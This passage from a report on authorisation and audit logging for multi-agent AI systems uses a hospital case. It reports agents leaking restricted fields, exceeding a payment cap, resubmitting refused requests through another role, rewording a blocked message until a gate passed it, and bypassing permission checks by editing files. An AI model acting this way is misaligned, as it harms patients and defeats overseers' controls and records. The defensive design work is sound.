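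| The records agent's own account | Everyone at the hospital | Read whole files | Never |
| **Effective authority** | **This patient** | **See the policy number and visit type** | **After 5 minutes** |

A records agent's account can open psychiatric notes because the agent also works for psychiatrists. When it works for a clerk, it can use only the permissions that both it and the clerk have, so it can't read a patient's depression diagnosis, which the clerk's job doesn't give her access to. It could read the diagnosis if the patient's psychiatrist had made the request.

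This rule would prevent some of the possible causes of the disclosure. The records agent could not summarise the whole file, and a hidden instruction in a scanned letter could not make it fetch the patient's history. But the system would still need labels on the data to stop the insurance agent from passing on a diagnosis that it found in shared notes left over from a psychiatrist's request.

The rule can also be too strict. The visit type is in the surgeon's notes, which the clerk isn't allowed to read, so an agent working for her isn't allowed to read them either. The hospital could let the clerk use a fixed-list reader like the one in FIDES, running under the hospital's authority, without letting her open the notes. Someone at the hospital should have to approve each such exception, because it deliberately passes information to a person with less access.

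### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from a 1988 article by the computer scientist Norm Hardy. The records agent would be a confused deputy if it used its own account's full permissions whenever the coordinator asked. Anyone who could send the coordinator a request could then learn what is in the psychiatric notes without breaking into any system.

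Ma, Shukla and colleagues (October 2026), in *EAIR*, measured how often this happens when nobody tries to hijack the agents. The researchers, from LMU Munich, Microsoft and the University of Notre Dame, built five simulated workplaces, each with its own roles, policies and permissions. Each workplace tested one way in which agents might break an organisation's rules while working together. The researchers ran ten models in each workplace, drawn from a list covering seven vendors, and analysed 1,158 runs. Software scored the results where it could, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the rest. The researchers include hospitals among the organisations the study applies to.

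In the delegation experiment, an employee asks an assistant agent an ordinary planning question. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent for personnel, finance or security. The specialist can read a full record, including fields the employee is not allowed to see, and the assistant relays its answer. The researchers chose vulnerable settings. The handoff carried no information about the employee's permissions, the specialist's instructions encouraged it to trust colleagues and answer fully, and its tool returned every field. However, the specialist could ask what the employee was allowed to see.

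Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs (78%). In one case, an employee called Alex asked about a project's third-quarter budget. Alex had permission to see six fields, such as the project's owner and planning window. The finance agent also disclosed four others, including a vendor's sealed bid of $2,437,910. In the 30 personnel runs, the agents never disclosed the colleague's pay, but they disclosed performance ratings in 21. The assistant added little protection, since it passed on 70 of the 73 disclosures it received.

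No specialist asked what the employee was allowed to see. Specialists used the channel in six runs, always after they had read the record, and asked only business questions, such as which financial year the employee meant. This is a strong reason not to rely on agents to check permissions on their own initiative. Rephrasing again hid many leaks from simple detectors, so a search for unique codes that the researchers had planted in the restricted fields found only 32 of the 70 leaks.

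Ma and colleagues then changed the handoff so that trusted software supplied the employee's identity, the subject of the request and the list of fields the employee could see. The software rejected any handoff that lacked this information. The specialist's instructions were to share only the permitted fields. Restricted information reached the employee in 0 of 20 runs.

This result supports sending permissions along with the request, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the two numbers. With only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate extends to 16%. All 20 used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the ten models in the original delegation test, so the change of model may explain part of the improvement. Some of the safety also came from blocked handoffs. In one run, the software rejected three handoff attempts, and the assistant answered from the public directory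 instead. The study counted an answer as useful if it contained a single relevant keyword, so it provides little evidence about how well the repaired system did its job.

The repaired system still relied on a model to withhold information that the model might already have read. The tool could instead return only the fields that the original requester may see. EAIR includes such a setting, but the researchers switched it off for the 90 runs. At the hospital, filtering the fields this way would keep the diagnosis out of the records agent's context when the request comes from the clerk.

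### Limits that need a common counter

A chain of grants can limit each action but not the total across several chains. Ma and colleagues tested this with five customer-service agents that dealt with the same customer over one quarter. Each agent could pay up to $20 in compensation without approval, but company policy capped the customer's total at $40. The customer, played by another model, asked each agent for money without mentioning earlier payments. The cap was in the employee handbook, but no software enforced it.

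The agents' total payments exceeded the $40 cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those each payment was within the $20 limit. In 33 of the 48 runs, the agent that broke the cap could already see the total. In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 had reached the cap exactly. The billing agent read the total and paid another $10, and the service-recovery agent then read that the total was $50 and paid $15. Agents had searched for the policy in only six of the 48 runs, and the agent that broke the cap explicitly acknowledged it in only one.

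Narrower tokens would not have prevented this, because every payment was within its agent's authority. The researchers then sent all payments through one service that added them up and refused any that would exceed the cap. In 20 new runs, again with GPT-5.6 Sol, the total never went over $40. But in some runs, the finance agent rejected a request and the agents resubmitted it through a role that could approve it alone, so the rejection had no effect. A system that tracks total payments across agents therefore also needs a shared record of refusals.

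The hospital might need to count the patient files that agents open for one clerk in a day. The service that keeps the count would have to check and update it in a single step. Otherwise, with a limit of 50, two agents could both read a count of 49 and each open another file.

### What existing tokens supply

Engineers can build most of a delegation chain from existing standards. The table gives Dantuluri and Sundi's reading of what four of them provide.

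| Mechanism | Traces authority to a person | Authority can only narrow | Useless to a thief | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Sender-bound tokens | No | No | Yes | No |
| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. Its 2020 token-exchange extension lets an agent trade one token for another that it can use with the next service. The new token can record both the user and the agents acting for her. At the hospital, this would connect the insurance agent's request to the coordinator and the clerk. The new token can also have narrower permissions, but the standard doesn't require this.

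A thief can use an ordinary token from another computer, but a sender-bound token works only for a sender who also has a particular private key. Two common versions are mutual TLS, in which the sender uses the key to set up the encrypted connection, and DPoP, in which it signs each request with the key. Neither helps if an attacker controls the agent, because the agent still has its key. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker also accepted a stolen token when the attacker could present the victim's identity, so this protection depends on how well the hospital guards the keys.

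Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats. One caveat might limit the token to a single patient, and another might make it expire at 11:05. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes a code from the token's identifier. Each new caveat produces a new code from the previous one:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

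sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. The holder receives the caveats and only the latest code, so it can add another caveat but can't remove one, because that would require an earlier code. The enforcement point knows K, so it can recompute the series and detect any change. It accepts a request only if every caveat holds, which makes the intersection rule part of the token.

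A coordinator can narrow a macaroon without contacting a server. This is convenient, but a central service may not know about the new token, which makes the chain harder to log and revoke. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker uses similar signatures but issues every token itself. They found no standard way to produce narrower, short-lived tokens for handoffs between agents, with each token bound to the receiving agent and checked by an enforcement point outside the model.

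### What frameworks provide by default

Dantuluri and Sundi compared four common tools for building agent systems against eight requirements, including traceable authority, attenuation (narrowing authority when it is delegated), revocation and checks outside the model. Three of the tools, the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the requirements by default. The fourth, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Its authorisation rules provide short-lived tokens that each work for only one server, which checks them outside the model. But MCP has no rule for attenuation when one agent delegates to another, and it does not trace authority through a chain of agents.

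Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. Their results apply to particular versions from 2026. None of the frameworks claims to be an authorisation system, so a hospital's developers would have to fill the gap. Systems in use may also fall short of the MCP specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, of which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

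The broker did much better in its own tests. It stopped four simulated attacks that all succeeded against a system with a shared credential: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. It also withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, negligible compared with a model's response time.

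Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. Their tests used no live model and did not connect the broker to any of the four tools. They also represented each action as one tool and one resource, but a real enforcement point has to work out what a request will do. A single database query, for example, can read several tables.

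The tests therefore support only the conclusion that a hijacked agent cannot exceed its grant if the broker and the identities work correctly. It can still misuse what the grant allows, for example by adding the diagnosis to an otherwise valid request.

### Checking each tool call

The enforcement point can also examine a tool call's contents. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate of the same name that intercepts tool calls before they run. It extracts all the text from a call, including text nested inside other values, and checks it against 22 patterns for attacks and sensitive data. Then it applies the organisation's policies.

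Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries with "or" conditions that resembled an attack. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Delay is therefore not a good reason to leave out such a gate, although a gate on a distant server would take longer.

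The attack results are less informative about hospital use. The 48 attacks used documented techniques of the kind that Aegis searches for, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new ones. Only two attacks tested data theft. Aegis detects personal data by matching recognisable formats, so a sentence about depression would probably pass unless the hospital wrote a policy to catch it.

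*Parallax* (2026), which tests a similar gate on a larger test set, shows the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. With its default settings, the gate blocked 277 of 280 attacks and no legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 but also 36% of the legitimate actions. One of the three attacks that the default settings missed sent data to a plausible-looking validation service, and a disclosure to the patient's real insurer would look even more ordinary.

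A gate also has to check every action, which was one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. Aegis modifies the software library through which an agent communicates with its model, and it doesn't cover calls made outside that library. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a test of Claude Code's permission system in which 36.8% of the actions that changed something bypassed the check, because the agent made them by editing files. The hospital can close this gap by having its database and the insurer's service accept requests only from the gate. An agent that bypassed the gate would then have no valid credential.

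The gate's log should also include the delegation chain. Nian and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the Aegis paper, report that Aegis records the session and the agent that made a call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it. The hospital could fix this by requiring a delegation token with every call and storing the token's chain with the gate's decision.

### Why revocation is difficult

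The effect of revoking a permission can depend on who granted it to each agent. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, give an example with two agents. In the first case, an organisation gives a permission to Agent 1, which passes it to Agent 2. In the second, the organisation has also given the permission directly to Agent 2. Each agent can do the same things in both cases, but if the organisation revokes Agent 1's permission, Agent 2 must stop in the first case and may continue in the second.

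A list of current permissions is therefore not enough. The system has to store each grant that could still affect a decision. Choi and colleagues prove that, for one permission and N agents, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) situations can be identical in who can currently pass authority to whom, yet require different decisions after some future revocation. For the hospital's four agents, that is 2⁶, or 64. Storing the distinctions takes only N(N−1)/2 bits, or 4,950 bits for 100 agents. A small database can easily hold the grants, as long as the designers keep the grants themselves and not just a list of who may do what.

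Language models are a poor substitute for such a database. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models pairs of cases that looked the same but required opposite decisions. With a short extract from the history of grants, the models got both answers right in 0 to 2 of 16 pairs. When they were also given the correct decision from a trusted source, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. The extracts were limited to 256 tokens and could leave out facts the models needed, so the low scores don't prove that the models reason badly about permissions, but they show the danger of letting an agent work from a summary of its own authority. The enforcement point should look up the grants and make the decision.

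Another difficulty is that a revoked token keeps working until it expires if the enforcement point checks only its signature and expiry time. An agent that makes two calls a second with a five-minute token could make up to 600 calls after the hospital withdraws its permission. Tallam, who works for the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza AI, summarises work by Parakhin that limits an agent's authority by number of actions instead of by time. An agent that had to renew its authority every 20 calls could make at most 20 calls after revocation, however fast it worked. Parakhin reports 120 times fewer unauthorised actions with this approach. Tallam also describes a protocol by Chen that sends out revocations within one second.

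Checking a central list before every call is stricter still, and Dantuluri and Sundi's broker checks for revocation each time. But if the list becomes unavailable, the hospital could either stop all its agents or let them continue with permissions that may no longer be valid. It could also stop them only from opening files or writing to insurers, and still allow harmless actions such as looking up the clinic's opening hours.

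Even immediate revocation affects only future actions. Tallam asks what should happen to results agents have already derived from data they are no longer allowed to use. If the hospital revokes the records agent's token at 10:45, the insurance agent may still have a summary it received at 10:42. The hospital would have to find each context, note and stored file that the summary reached, delete what it can, and cancel any pending actions, but it could not recall a message the insurer had already read.

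## What an audit record must contain

Whether the hospital wants to find every copy of a leaked summary or to answer the patient's complaint, it depends on what its system wrote down while the agents were working. One way to decide what to write down is to start from the conclusion an auditor will later have to reach. Nian and colleagues express that conclusion as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

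An audit record must contain the action under audit (s), its context (c), a verdict on whether the action complied with a stated policy (ν), the person or component responsible (r), and protection against unnoticed changes to the record (σ).

If the hospital's inquiry succeeds, it might conclude that the insurance agent sent the insurer the psychiatric diagnosis (s) on its second attempt, after the enforcement point had blocked the first (c). This broke the rule that insurers may receive only a policy number, a visit type and a date (ν). The agent was working for the coordinator, which was working for the clerk, who had approved the message without opening its attachment (r). A separate logging service had signed every entry, so a later change would be detectable (σ).

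### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues derive one condition from each part of the verdict.

- Action recoverability: the record contains the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct their effects. An entry for a database query fails this condition if it omits the query and the answer.
- Lifecycle coverage: the record contains the stages of the job, including retries, approvals and handoffs.
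- Policy checkability: the record contains the facts that the organisation's rules refer to.
- Responsibility attribution: an auditor can follow each action back to the person who started the job.
- Evidence integrity: an auditor can detect later changes, for instance because each entry includes a code computed from the one before.

An auditor cannot check a rule against an action or a lifecycle stage that the record leaves out, so policy checkability depends on action recoverability and lifecycle coverage. All of these depend on evidence integrity, because even a complete log proves little if somebody could have rewritten it.

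Nian and colleagues argue informally that the list is complete. They count speed of detection as part of policy checkability, and treat privacy as a limit on how people collect evidence. Their argument applies only to a verdict with these five parts, which do not include whether anyone could have stopped the disclosure. The hospital wants to know that too, so it would also need to record what the clerk's screen displayed and how long she had to respond.

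### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Some rules, such as "this tool requires prior approval from a user", are simple enough for software to check against a log. Nian and colleagues call them structural policies. Checking one has three possible outcomes: the agents complied, they violated the rule, or nobody can tell from the record.

Let F be the set of facts that a rule needs, and let F̂(sᵢ) be the facts that the record preserves about step sᵢ. If s₁ to sₘ are all the steps that could bear on the rule, an auditor can decide it only if

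F ⊆ F̂(s₁) ∪ F̂(s₂) ∪ … ∪ F̂(sₘ)

If even one needed fact appears in none of those steps, the condition fails and the rule is undecidable, no matter how many events are logged.

For example, suppose a hospital requires a clerk to approve every message to an insurer, but its log records only the sender, recipient and time of each message, not the approval. If a clerk approved Monday's message and nobody approved Tuesday's, an auditor could not tell from the log which one broke the rule. More entries of the same kind wouldn't help.

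The result follows almost directly from the definitions, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. It is stricter than a sensible auditor would be in some cases. If the rule required approval only for messages with medical details, an auditor who read a message and found none would clear it without looking for an approval. The result is also too lenient, because a fact can be in the log and still be useless. If an entry shows only that the clerk approved something at 10:44, the auditor can't tell whether she approved a particular message, so the approval has to identify the message it covers.

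Before the hospital switches the agents on, its engineers can use the result to list the facts an auditor would need for each rule and check that the log format has a place for every one. They should also avoid blank fields. An empty "approver" field could mean that nobody approved the action, that it needed no approval, or that the software failed to record the approval. When no approval is needed, the software can enter "not required under rule 6" instead. Nian and colleagues leave open a similar problem with whole stages of a job, but suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each stage may help.

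None of this covers rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. Labels on data help a little. If the system has labelled a passage "psychiatric", software can check a rule about psychiatric data, but the check is only as accurate as the label.

### A full record of a handoff and a tool call

The table has two entries from the hospital's booking job, as a well-designed enforcement point might write them. In the first, the coordinator passes the coverage request to the insurance agent. In the second, the insurance agent writes to the insurer.

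| Field | Handoff (event 3) | Tool call (event 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 208 | 208 |
| Time | 10:42:07 | 10:44:15 |
| Acting agent | Coordinator, copy 2, version 5.1 | Insurance agent, copy 7, version 3.4 |
| Recipient | Insurance agent, copy 7 | Insurer's coverage service |
| Parent event | Event 2: records agent opens the file | Event 3: the handoff |
| Related events | None | Event 4: blocked first attempt; event 5: clerk's approval |
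| Delegation chain | Clerk 114 → coordinator | Clerk 114 → coordinator → insurance agent |
| Permission used | Delegate coverage request for this patient | Request cover for this patient |
| Data classes | Insurance details, visit type, psychiatric notes | Insurance details, visit type, unclassified free text |
| Contents | Stored copy A-771 | Stored copy A-774 |
| Policy applied | Version 14, rule 6 | Version 14, rule 3 |
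| Decision | Allowed | Held for approval, then allowed |
| Approver | Not required under rule 6 | Clerk 114 at 10:44:12, attachment unopened |
| Result | Accepted | Delivered, insurer's receipt 88213 |

With these entries, an investigator could explain the disclosure in a few minutes. The coordinator's handoff already contained psychiatric notes, so the failure began no later than event 3. The enforcement point blocked the insurance agent's first message. The agent then reworded the same information, and the enforcement point no longer detected it as psychiatric. The clerk was the last safeguard, and she approved the message without opening the attachment.

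The policy version matters because rules change. If the hospital tightens rule 3 in March, an auditor looking at a message from January needs the January wording. The record stores references to the message contents because the messages include the diagnosis, and the hospital can keep the messages in a separate store that fewer people can open.

### Why to record blocked attempts, retries and handoffs

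Many logs contain only the actions that succeeded. Such a log would hold two unremarkable entries for the customer-records email in Nian and colleagues' opening case. It would omit the agent's first attempt to send a different email, the policy check that blocked it, and the person who approved the reworded version. Without these details, an auditor can't distinguish a run in which nothing was blocked from one in which an agent reworded a message until it got through.

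A record of refusals is useful even when no retry follows. A run of blocks on harmless messages suggests that a rule is too strict, and a block on a request nobody made may be the first sign of a prompt injection. Software also needs the record to stop agents from taking a rejected request to another role, as they did in Ma and colleagues' payment experiment.

Recording handoffs helps identify what to fix. Without event 3, the hospital could trace the message only as far as the insurance agent, and might spend a week rewriting that agent's instructions. The coordinator, which sent the diagnosis to the insurance agent, would still pass along the next patient's notes in the same way.

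The timing of an entry also affects what it can prove. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which the software must record a refusal or an escalation before the action could run, because an entry written afterwards cannot show that the check happened in time. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the format requires an entry before every action that changes something outside the agent, and a second entry should record the result afterwards. If the system crashes and the hospital finds a decision to send a message but no result, it knows to ask the insurer whether the message arrived. Because the software itself labels an entry as written before the action, the format has an optional field for a timestamp from an outside service.

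Audit records take little space. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day would fill 10 to 20 megabytes a day, or at most about 7 gigabytes a year. This excludes the messages themselves, which Sharif's format stores separately.

### Why a model's stated reasons are not proof

Agents often produce an explanation along with an action. The insurance agent might have written that it was attaching background information to speed up the insurer's decision. The hospital should keep these explanations because they may point investigators towards a cause, but they don't prove it, as the misleading self-descriptions in Gunsilius and colleagues' tests illustrate.

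An auditor has to distinguish what influenced an action from what justified it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, points out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Conversely, a surgeon's note may fully justify a six-week follow-up without having influenced it, if the agent chose six weeks because that was its default.

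The record can at least list what was in the agent's context when it acted, which narrows the possible influences. The parent event is more reliable evidence, because the harness tracks which handoff started each piece of work. But it explains only why the insurance agent wrote to the insurer, not why the message included a diagnosis. To test an explanation, investigators would have to rerun the agent with one input changed.

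### Measuring a record on ten actions

Nian and colleagues define measures for each condition. The hospital's booking job can illustrate them, this time with the kind of log that an ordinary agent framework might keep. The job consisted of ten relevant actions:

1. The coordinator asks the records agent for the patient's details.
2. The records agent opens the file.
3. The coordinator hands the coverage request to the insurance agent.
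4. The insurance agent tries to write to the insurer, and the enforcement point blocks the message.
5. The clerk approves a reworded message.
6. The insurance agent sends it.
7. The coordinator searches the calendar.
8. The coordinator books the visit.
9. The coordinator asks the messaging agent to text the patient.
10. The messaging agent sends the text.

The log contains the three handoffs (1, 3 and 9) and the five successful tool calls (2, 6, 7, 8 and 10), but not the block or the approval. If an auditor needs each action's time, actor, target, contents and result, the log has all five for handoffs but only the first three for tool calls. The coordinator's entries name the clerk, but the other agents' entries don't identify the handoff they were working on. With several bookings running at once, nobody can reliably match those entries to handoffs by time.

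The hospital wants to check that its agents follow five rules. Only the records agent may open files. Agents may text patients only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Insurers may receive only the three permitted facts. A clerk must approve every message to an insurer. After a block, an agent may not try again without approval.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions recorded | 8 of 10 | 80% |
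| Share of required facts recoverable, averaged over recorded actions | (5 × 3/5 + 3 × 5/5) ÷ 8 | 75% |
| Share of stages recorded | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Share of rules decidable | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Share of actions with a complete chain to the clerk | 5 of 10 | 50% |

The six stages are the patient lookup, the handover of the request, the blocked attempt, the approval, the sent message, and the booking and notification. The log is missing the blocked attempt and the approval. Nian and colleagues also measure how many actions are missing, two in this case, because a missing stage might contain one action or a thousand.

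From the log, an auditor can check only whether the hospital followed its rules about opening files and texting hours. The clerk approved the message, so the hospital followed its approval rule but can't prove it. Adding the block and the approval to the log, each with its message number, would let the auditor check two more rules. The auditor would still need the contents of the message to check the rule about the three permitted facts.

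Any one of these percentages can be misleading. If the coordinator had made 90 more calendar searches and the log included them all, the share of actions recorded would rise to 98% and the share with a complete chain to 95%, but three of the five rules would still be undecidable. If the hospital stopped logging tool calls, the share of actions recorded would drop to 30%, but the share of recoverable facts would rise to 100%, because that measure excludes unrecorded actions. It would be better to calculate the measures separately for each type of action, and to require 100% for anything that sends patient data outside the hospital.

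Nian and colleagues count a system as auditable when every measure reaches a threshold chosen for that deployment, but they give no guidance on choosing the thresholds. The hospital also can't use the log alone to work out what share of actions was recorded, because unrecorded actions don't appear in it. A test run against mock services would help, since engineers can list every action independently and compare that list with the log.

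### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an agent system should also publish an Auditability Card, a short form with six questions. They partly fill in a card for Aegis, the gate for tool calls. The last column gives answers for the hospital's log in the ten-action example, assuming an administrator can edit the log.

| Question | Aegis | The hospital's log |
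|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and decision | Handoffs, and successful tool calls without contents or results |
| Which stages does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation chains | No blocks or approvals |
| Which policies can software check? | Configurable rules, with each decision stored beside the call | Who opened files and when texts went out |
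| What chain of responsibility is available? | The agent that made the call and its session, with only part of the chain behind it | Complete for the coordinator's actions only |
| What protects the record from changes? | Linked and signed entries | Nothing |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | No plan |

The card has no score, and vendors fill it in about their own products, so it can't replace a test. It would be most useful before a purchase, when a hospital could ask which stages a product covers and learn about missing approvals before a patient complains. Nian and colleagues also suggest that agent frameworks generate part of the card from their own settings, which would help keep the answers consistent with what the software does.

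Some evidence suggests that existing tools would score poorly. Nian and colleagues compared 11 earlier systems and proposals and found none that addressed all five conditions. Evidence integrity and lifecycle coverage were the most neglected. Wang and colleagues found that no benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain from evidence to action, and that few works report protection against tampering. Both results come from reading published work, and Wang and colleagues caution that their selection is not exhaustive.

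A third, weaker piece of evidence is a scan of six open-source agent projects, cited by Nian and colleagues. It produced 617 findings, but these concern security rather than records, and only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it classed 615 of 680 initial findings as likely false alarms. They also acknowledge that they have not yet measured all five conditions on a single deployed system, so their work does not show how well the framework would serve in a real inquiry.

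### Linking a run to the history of its model

The entries for job 208 include the agents' version numbers, which are useful only if the hospital can look up what changed in each version. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that covers a model's whole life cycle, from its training data through testing and release to incidents in use.

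In one hypothetical case, a health system introduces an AI assistant that drafts visit notes. Months later, staff notice delays in following up abnormal test results, often for patients whose notes the assistant drafted. Investigators need to know which version was running at the time, what instructions it had, and who approved expanding its use beyond a small pilot. In many organisations this information is scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

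Ojewale and colleagues propose logging human decisions in the same sequence as technical events. An approval, a waiver of a normal safeguard, or a formal statement about licensing or testing each becomes an entry with an owner, a reason and a scope. An organisation can then set rules about the sequence, for example that an approval must come before any release. They built a small Python library to demonstrate that ordinary training and deployment software can produce such entries. They stress that the trail establishes the order of events but not that one caused another.

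The hospital would need both this history and its record of individual jobs. Suppose version 5.1 of the coordinator went live on Monday with a new instruction to include relevant background in every handoff. Investigators could trace job 208 to version 5.1 through the job's entries, then use the model's history to find who approved the instruction. But Ojewale and colleagues' list of events could not replace the job record because, as Nian and colleagues note, it doesn't cover tool calls, retries or delegation between agents.

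### Proposed formats

Several people have proposed common formats for agent records, so that an auditor can read logs from different vendors. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) mainly covers tasks that involve more than one organisation. In one of its examples, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Her agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all took part, and she can't tell which was at fault without linked records.

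One proposal calls for four kinds of record. Interaction records cover prompts, approvals and refusals. Action records cover what happened at the tool or service that carried out a request. Delegation records cover who passed authority to whom. Authorisation transition records cover every change in permissions, so that an auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. Each party records its own part, and a common trace number links the parts.

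Sharif's format covers one agent's session at a time. Each entry has 12 mandatory fields, and the outcome of an action must be recorded as success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. The format replaces the contents of messages with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes.

| | Ojewale and colleagues | Kühlewind and Birkholz | Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|
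| Covers | A model's life | Jobs across organisations | One agent's session |
| Person behind an action | Named for approvals and waivers | Named in the sample action record | No dedicated field |
| Link between events | Model, dataset and deployment numbers | Trace number and the event that led to this one | The previous entry |
| Contents of a call | Hashes and redacted summaries | Target and operation only, in the sample | Hashes |
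| Blocked calls | Alerts from safety filters | No sample | "Denied", with optional reason codes |

The differences between the drafts would matter in an inquiry. Both have a field for a parent record, but Kühlewind and Birkholz use it to identify the event that prompted the action, while Sharif uses it to identify the previous entry in the log. Sharif's example of a £500 payment has six entries, none of which identifies the person who asked for the payment. In Sharif's format, "success" in an entry written before an action means that the action was permitted, but in an entry written afterwards it means that the action was completed. Separate fields for the decision and the result, as in the entries for job 208, avoid this confusion.

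None of the three formats has a dedicated field for the classes of data an action touched. The omission is surprising in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, because one of their motivating examples is an assistant that shares a user's address with a delivery company. Their sample records are only illustrations, and a later version could add the field. They also say their design cannot help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

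The proposals agree more closely on who should write the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz want an auditing service independent of the agent, and Sharif recommends a separate recording component for any agent whose identity an outside authority has certified. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes an independent custodian.

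All four agent-record proposals are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after at most six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Kühlewind and Birkholz's current version dates from 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027, while Sharif's dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Both are individual drafts, not adopted standards. Sharif's draft is labelled "Standards Track", but this expresses only its author's aim, and the IETF's page for the draft lists no intended status. Sharif also wrongly gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duty for high-risk systems.

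An attempt to form an IETF working group on auditing agents has so far failed. In May 2026, Kühlewind requested an IETF session with that aim (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). According to the IETF's page, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft backed the request, and its status changed to "declined" on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz have continued the work without a group, and have since posted the September version of their draft.

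A hospital that needs a log before a standard is ready can borrow from the drafts. Kühlewind and Birkholz's trace numbers and delegation chains would connect the four agents to the clerk, and Sharif's paired entries would record decisions as well as results. The hospital would have to add its own fields for data classes, policy versions and what the approver saw. If it keeps each fact in a separate, clearly defined field, converting the log to a later standard should mostly involve renaming fields.

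## Making the record hard to alter or lose

The hospital's log in the ten-action example has no protection against changes. An administrator could alter the time of a late-night text to a patient, and an auditor would have no way to tell. A disk failure could also destroy the log. Designers deal with alteration mainly by making a log tamper-evident, which means that later changes can be detected. They prevent loss by keeping copies and setting storage rules.

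### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns text of any length into a hash of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. Finding two texts with the same hash should be infeasible, so an auditor who has kept only the hash can check later whether a long document has changed.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the new event and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eventᵢ)

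H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. The table shows four entries from the booking job, with invented four-character codes in place of real hashes.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator hands the request to the insurance agent | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Enforcement point blocks the insurance agent's message | 3fa1 | 9c42 |
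| 3 | Clerk 114 approves a reworded message | 9c42 | 71de |
| 4 | Insurance agent sends the reworded message | 71de | b805 |

Suppose the administrator changes "blocks" to "allows" in entry 2. An auditor who hashes the new text gets e67a instead of the stored 9c42, so entry 2 fails the check. The administrator can replace the stored hash with e67a, but then entry 3 fails, because it still gives 9c42 as the previous hash. Correcting entry 3 changes its hash, so entry 4 fails. If the administrator corrects entry 4 too, every check passes. The log's final hash is now 5d93, and only someone who had kept the old final hash, b805, could detect the change.

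A hash chain alone therefore doesn't protect against someone who controls the whole file. It also doesn't reveal truncation, the removal of entries from the end. If the administrator deletes entry 4, the other three still form a valid chain.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten different positions. The hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but not at the last entry, which no later hash covers. The simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes. An attacker who did would have escaped detection at all ten positions.

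### Signatures and disposable keys

The logging service digitally signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator who lacks the private key can no longer rewrite the chain, but can still truncate it, because the signatures on the remaining entries stay valid. Signatures also don't help if the administrator can read the private key or if the hospital wants to change its own log.

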